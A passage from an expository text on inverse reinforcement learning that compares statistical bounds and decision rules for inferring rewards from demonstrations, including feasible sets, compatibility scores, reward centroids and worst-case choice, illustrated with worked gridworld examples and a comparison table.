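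Neither part bounds the error in the reward. In the 36-cell gridworld described earlier, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 10,000. When the program was given the constraints, its policy error shrank towards 0 as the number of demonstrations grew. The reward it inferred was much closer to the expert's when they limited the sum of the weights' absolute values than when they limited the sum of their squares. They attribute this to the first limit favouring rewards that are 0 in most cells, as the true reward was.

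The 2026 result bounds the errors in the learned policy and reward weights for tasks of a fixed length. It measures the policy error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each trajectory is under the expert and under the learner. This divergence falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, apart from any error that even the best reward in the class would make. Halving the part that falls takes twice as many demonstrations, whereas the older 1/√n rate required four times as many. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n, like the standard error above.

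The theorem measures errors in the weights by how strongly they affect behaviour. If we treat each of the 100 choices in the two rooms as a separate demonstration, this means multiplying the squared error in the gap by γ²p(1 − p). The result is 0.01 both for the expert who chooses B 75% of the time, where the standard error is 0.46, and for the one who chooses it 99% of the time, where the standard error is 2.01. An error that is small on this scale can therefore be a large error in the reward.

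An error that doesn't affect behaviour counts as 0 on the same scale. The features "being in B" and "choosing B", which failed the rank test earlier, allow such errors in the endless two-room task. The theorem excludes these cases by assumption. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their analysis still applies if we treat all rewards that produce the same behaviour as one, but then the analysis can't help us choose among those rewards.

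The 1/n rate for the weights is provably the best possible when transitions are deterministic and the expert's reward belongs to the class. With random transitions, it is still unknown whether a method can be both computationally practical and as accurate as the data allow.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) give a bound on the reward, but only after choosing one reward from the set. They first fit a policy to the record by maximum likelihood. Among the rewards that explain this policy, they then choose the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert uses it in the long run. Exactly one reward meets this condition.

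For our 75% expert, the chosen reward gives 0.44 for being in B and 0.88 for choosing it, apart from a constant. The true reward gives 2.20 for being in B and nothing for choosing it. With more data, the estimate converges to the chosen reward, whatever the true reward is. Belomestny and colleagues say that their method selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

Their bound applies when the data are one long record in which the expert's behaviour soon stops depending on where it started, and when every policy considered gives each action at least some minimum probability. If a limited number of parameters describes the policies well, the squared reward error falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. The error can fall much more slowly when states are continuous. For example, if states have six dimensions and the observer knows only that the action values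 have bounded slopes, the squared error falls as about N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent.

### Estimating every reward that fits

An observer can try to report the whole feasible set of rewards instead of choosing one. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues with explicitly defining this set and giving the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate it for endless discounted tasks. The estimated set must be close to the true one with high probability.

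Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how many samples this takes when the observer can query a simulator about any state and action. For a task of H steps, the number must grow at least in proportion to

(H³|S||A|/ε²) (log(1/δ) + |S|),

and sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. When there are many states, the number of samples grows with the square of the number of states. Going from 100 states to 10,000 therefore multiplies it by nearly 10,000.

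This approach shows the observer everything that the demonstrations leave undetermined. In the earlier example with three rooms, the set contains rewards that favour A over C and rewards that favour C over A, so the observer knows that the record isn't enough to predict where the expert will go if B closes. However, the set doesn't help with the decision itself, and a program cannot list its infinitely many members.

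Reinforcement learning copes with large environments by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in a few known features, but Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that this assumption does not make the feasible set easy to learn. Their proof uses a task with a single step, many possible states and two actions. In every state, the first action has an unknown reward θ between −1 and 1, and the second has a reward of 0. If a strictly optimal expert always takes the first action, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if the expert takes the second action in just one state, θ must be 0.

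An observer who has not sampled every state may have missed that one exception, so they cannot tell whether the expert's behaviour is consistent with a whole interval of rewards or only one. With a million states, a reliable method needs at least a million samples of the expert's choices, even though the reward has only one unknown number.

### Scoring how well a reward fits

Lazzati and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the question of whether a reward fits with the question of how well it fits. The score of a reward r is

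(highest possible return under r) − (expert's return under r).

A score of 0 means the reward belongs to the feasible set, and a higher score means a worse fit. The observer proposes a reward, and the method accepts it if its estimated score is below a chosen threshold.

In their example, an expert who could eat a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 0, 1 and 0. The feasible set excludes both, but their scores are 0.01 and 1, so the first describes the expert much better. Swapping the first reward's values for cake and soup leaves its score at 0.01, because watching someone eat a muffin reveals nothing about how they rank the other two.

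In the million-state task, suppose all states are equally likely and the expert makes its one exception. A weight of θ = 1 then has a score of only one millionth. Missing the exception changes the feasible set completely but barely changes the score, so scoring needs far fewer samples. In environments with linear structure, the number of samples depends on the number of features and the length of the task, but not the number of states.

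The method first explores the environment, without needing to know which rewards the observer will ask about. It then estimates the two returns separately for each proposed reward. If the estimated scores are accurate to within ε, the observer can raise the threshold by ε to avoid rejecting good rewards, or lower it by ε to avoid accepting bad ones. Lazzati and colleagues also allow for an imperfect expert whose shortfall lies in a known range. The score then measures how far outside that range the shortfall would be under the proposed reward.

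The score's main weakness is that it depends on the reward's scale. Suppose our expert in the two rooms switches in A and stays in B, and someone proposes a reward of 1 for each step in A. The expert earns 1 under this reward and an agent that never leaves A earns 2, so the score is 1. Dividing the reward by 100 lowers the score to 0.01, as low as that of the good muffin reward, although the reward still gets the expert's preference backwards. The paper limits how large a reward can be but not how small. A low score therefore means little unless the observer has first put all the candidate rewards on the same scale.

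### Taking the average

An observer who has to act can look for the policy that does best on average over the rewards that fit. Return is linear in the reward, so this policy is the best one for the average reward, and the observer needs to plan only once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* calls this average the reward centroid and derives simple formulas for it:

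- For a strictly optimal expert with a deterministic policy, the centroid gives 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there.
- For an entropy-regularised expert, it gives log π(a|s), provided that the expert can reach every state.

(Both formulas leave out a positive factor and a constant shift.)

An average over an unbounded set doesn't exist, so the observer must first decide which part of the feasible set to include. Treating all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely is a natural choice, but it favours some policies before the observer has any data. For example, when rewards in the two rooms depend only on the room, going to A and staying there is optimal for half of them, and going to B and staying there is optimal for the other half. The other two deterministic policies are optimal only if both rooms have exactly the same reward,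 which has probability 0.

The centroid paper instead limits the value of each state and the loss from each inferior action. Within these limits, every deterministic policy of a strictly optimal expert corresponds to the same volume of rewards. For an entropy-regularised expert, the same is true of all policies whose action probabilities stay above a chosen minimum. These volumes are equal in the expert's own environment but may differ in a new one. The paper uses this distribution only to choose among the remaining rewards, and doesn't claim that real rewards follow it.

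In the two rooms, the centroid for an expert who switches in A and stays in B is a reward of 1 for each of those two actions. This is twice the 1/2-and-1/2 reward from the first section, so it also ranks every policy correctly as long as nothing changes. If the two actions in A swap effects, both rewards make an agent keep choosing "switch".

The paper's simulations show the same tendency. In a grid of 100 cells, the researchers reversed the effects of the four direction actions and then planned with the centroid. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions, even though these now moved the agent the opposite way. Repeating the actions may be right when the movements themselves are the goal, as in dancing, but it is wrong when the goal is to reach a place, as in driving home.

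Estimating the centroid is easy for a strictly optimal expert, because seeing an action once is enough. In the two rooms, if every demonstration visits both rooms, the paper's bound is four demonstrations for 95% confidence. For an entropy-regularised expert, the bound grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest action. For estimating every entry to within 0.5 with the same confidence, the bound is about 8,500 demonstrations if that probability is 25% and about 213,000 if it is 1%.

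### Preparing for the worst case

A more cautious observer can choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write this rule as

choose x to minimise the maximum, over all rewards r that fit, of loss(r, x),

where x can be a policy, a forecast or a reward. The value of this minimum is also useful, because it shows how much the observer still stands to lose after choosing as well as possible. If that loss is too large, the observer needs another kind of evidence before acting.

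In the three-room example, suppose the best room earns 1 and the worst earns 0. After B closes, an agent that always goes to A could lose up to 1 per step compared with going to C, and vice versa. Tossing a coin each time limits the expected loss to 1/2 per step. This rule protects against the worst result but gives up the chance of a perfect one. If the true rewards are 0 in A and 0.9 in C, for example, tossing a coin loses an average of 0.45 per step, while always going to C loses nothing.

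When the observer wants to estimate a number, the rule picks the midpoint of the possible range. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person, Alice, who assigns unknown values to three kinds of object on a road, and estimated how much more return one policy gives her than another. Six pieces of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons, narrowed the difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

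The range is finite only because the observer limits the possible rewards beforehand. Lazzati and Metelli require each entry of the reward to lie between 0 and 1, and a wider limit could give a wider range and a different midpoint. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, works only for comparing two policies. Other uses need their own algorithms, and the worst-case problem can be much harder to solve when x is a policy for a new environment.

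Rob-ReL's guarantee also assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the evidence with some room to spare. A demonstration from an optimal expert leaves no room, because the expert's shortfall must be 0 and a shortfall can't be negative. The observer therefore has to allow the expert a small positive shortfall, even if the expert is perfect. The less room there is, the more data the guarantee requires.

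### One forecast by four methods

The earlier jammed-door example shows how much these approaches can differ even when the observer has unlimited data. The expert, who chose B 75% of the time while the door worked, now chooses "switch" in A 50% of the time. The observer doesn't know this and assumes only that v(s), the free number for each state in the earlier reward formula, lies between −2.5 and 2.5. The true reward meets this limit, apart from a constant.

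| Method | Forecast probability of "switch" in A |
|---|---|
| Keep every reward that fits | 20% to 97% |
| Take the reward with the smallest average square | 71% |
| Take the average reward | 75% |
| Minimise the largest error in the forecast | 59% |

Only the first row shows how little the observer knows. The averaging method predicts that the expert will behave exactly as before. The worst-case forecast is the closest single number, but partly by luck, because the forecast depends on the assumed limits. It falls to 51% if each v(s) may lie between −5 and 5, and rises to 70% if the limits are −1.1 and 1.1.

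More choices recorded before the door jammed would not narrow the range in the first row, but 100 choices recorded afterwards are enough to estimate the probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points.
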